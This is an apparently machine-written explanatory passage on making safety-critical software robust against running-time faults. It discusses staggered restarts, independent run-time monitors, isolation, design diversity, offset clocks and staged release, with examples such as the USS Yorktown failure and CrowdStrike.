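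Operators can also stagger the restarts of redundant units. If an aircraft has four units and each needs a restart every 120 days, an airline can restart one unit every 30 days. Because restarts hide the fault from the people who could fix it, the maker should keep one test copy running without restarts, so that it has always been running longer than any copy in service.

A run-time monitor checks a running system and acts when the system breaks a rule. For module B, the rule could be that every request gets a reply or a resend within six seconds. The monitor needs its own clock, because a monitor that copied B's guard and read A's register would stop at the same moment as B. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making monitors as independent of the main system as possible. If the monitor restarted B, the restart would clear the frozen time, and B would work for another 49 days.

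Monitoring an assumption can give earlier warning than monitoring the output. An alarm that sounded when the register had used 90% of its range would give the operators almost five days to act. But somebody would have to know that the range mattered, which is another reason to write contracts. The right response depends on the whole system. The National Research Council warns that a component that tries to keep working after an error can interfere with one better placed to respond, so shutting down is sometimes safer.

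Isolation limits how far an error can spread. Engineers can run functions on separate hardware or stop programs from writing to each other's memory. In 1997, a software failure disabled the propulsion of an American warship, the USS Yorktown, and a Navy engineer blamed the ship's use of a commercial operating system without enough separation between programs. Isolation also makes contracts more reliable, because modules can then affect each other only through connections the engineers know about. Isolation would not have helped module B, which reads A's clock through one of these known connections.

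The experiments with separately written programs showed that using different implementations helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams make no mistakes in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on its own random tenth of those and never on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, but two versions fail together on one input in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent.

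A cheaper way to make copies differ may work better against running-time faults. Three copies of the timer could each have their own clock, with starting values a third of the range apart. The clocks would return to zero more than 16 days apart, so the first failure would come while the other two copies still worked. This would not stop a planted fault that measured time without using these clocks. A backup that uses no software gives stronger protection and lets designers rely less on the software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

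Staged release gives a maker time to withdraw a change before it reaches everyone. It works well when the change itself sets off the fault, as with CrowdStrike's rules. For faults that depend on running time, the early machines need a long enough lead over the rest to reveal the fault first. Module B would need a lead of about 50 days, which is impossible for a team that replaces the module every week.
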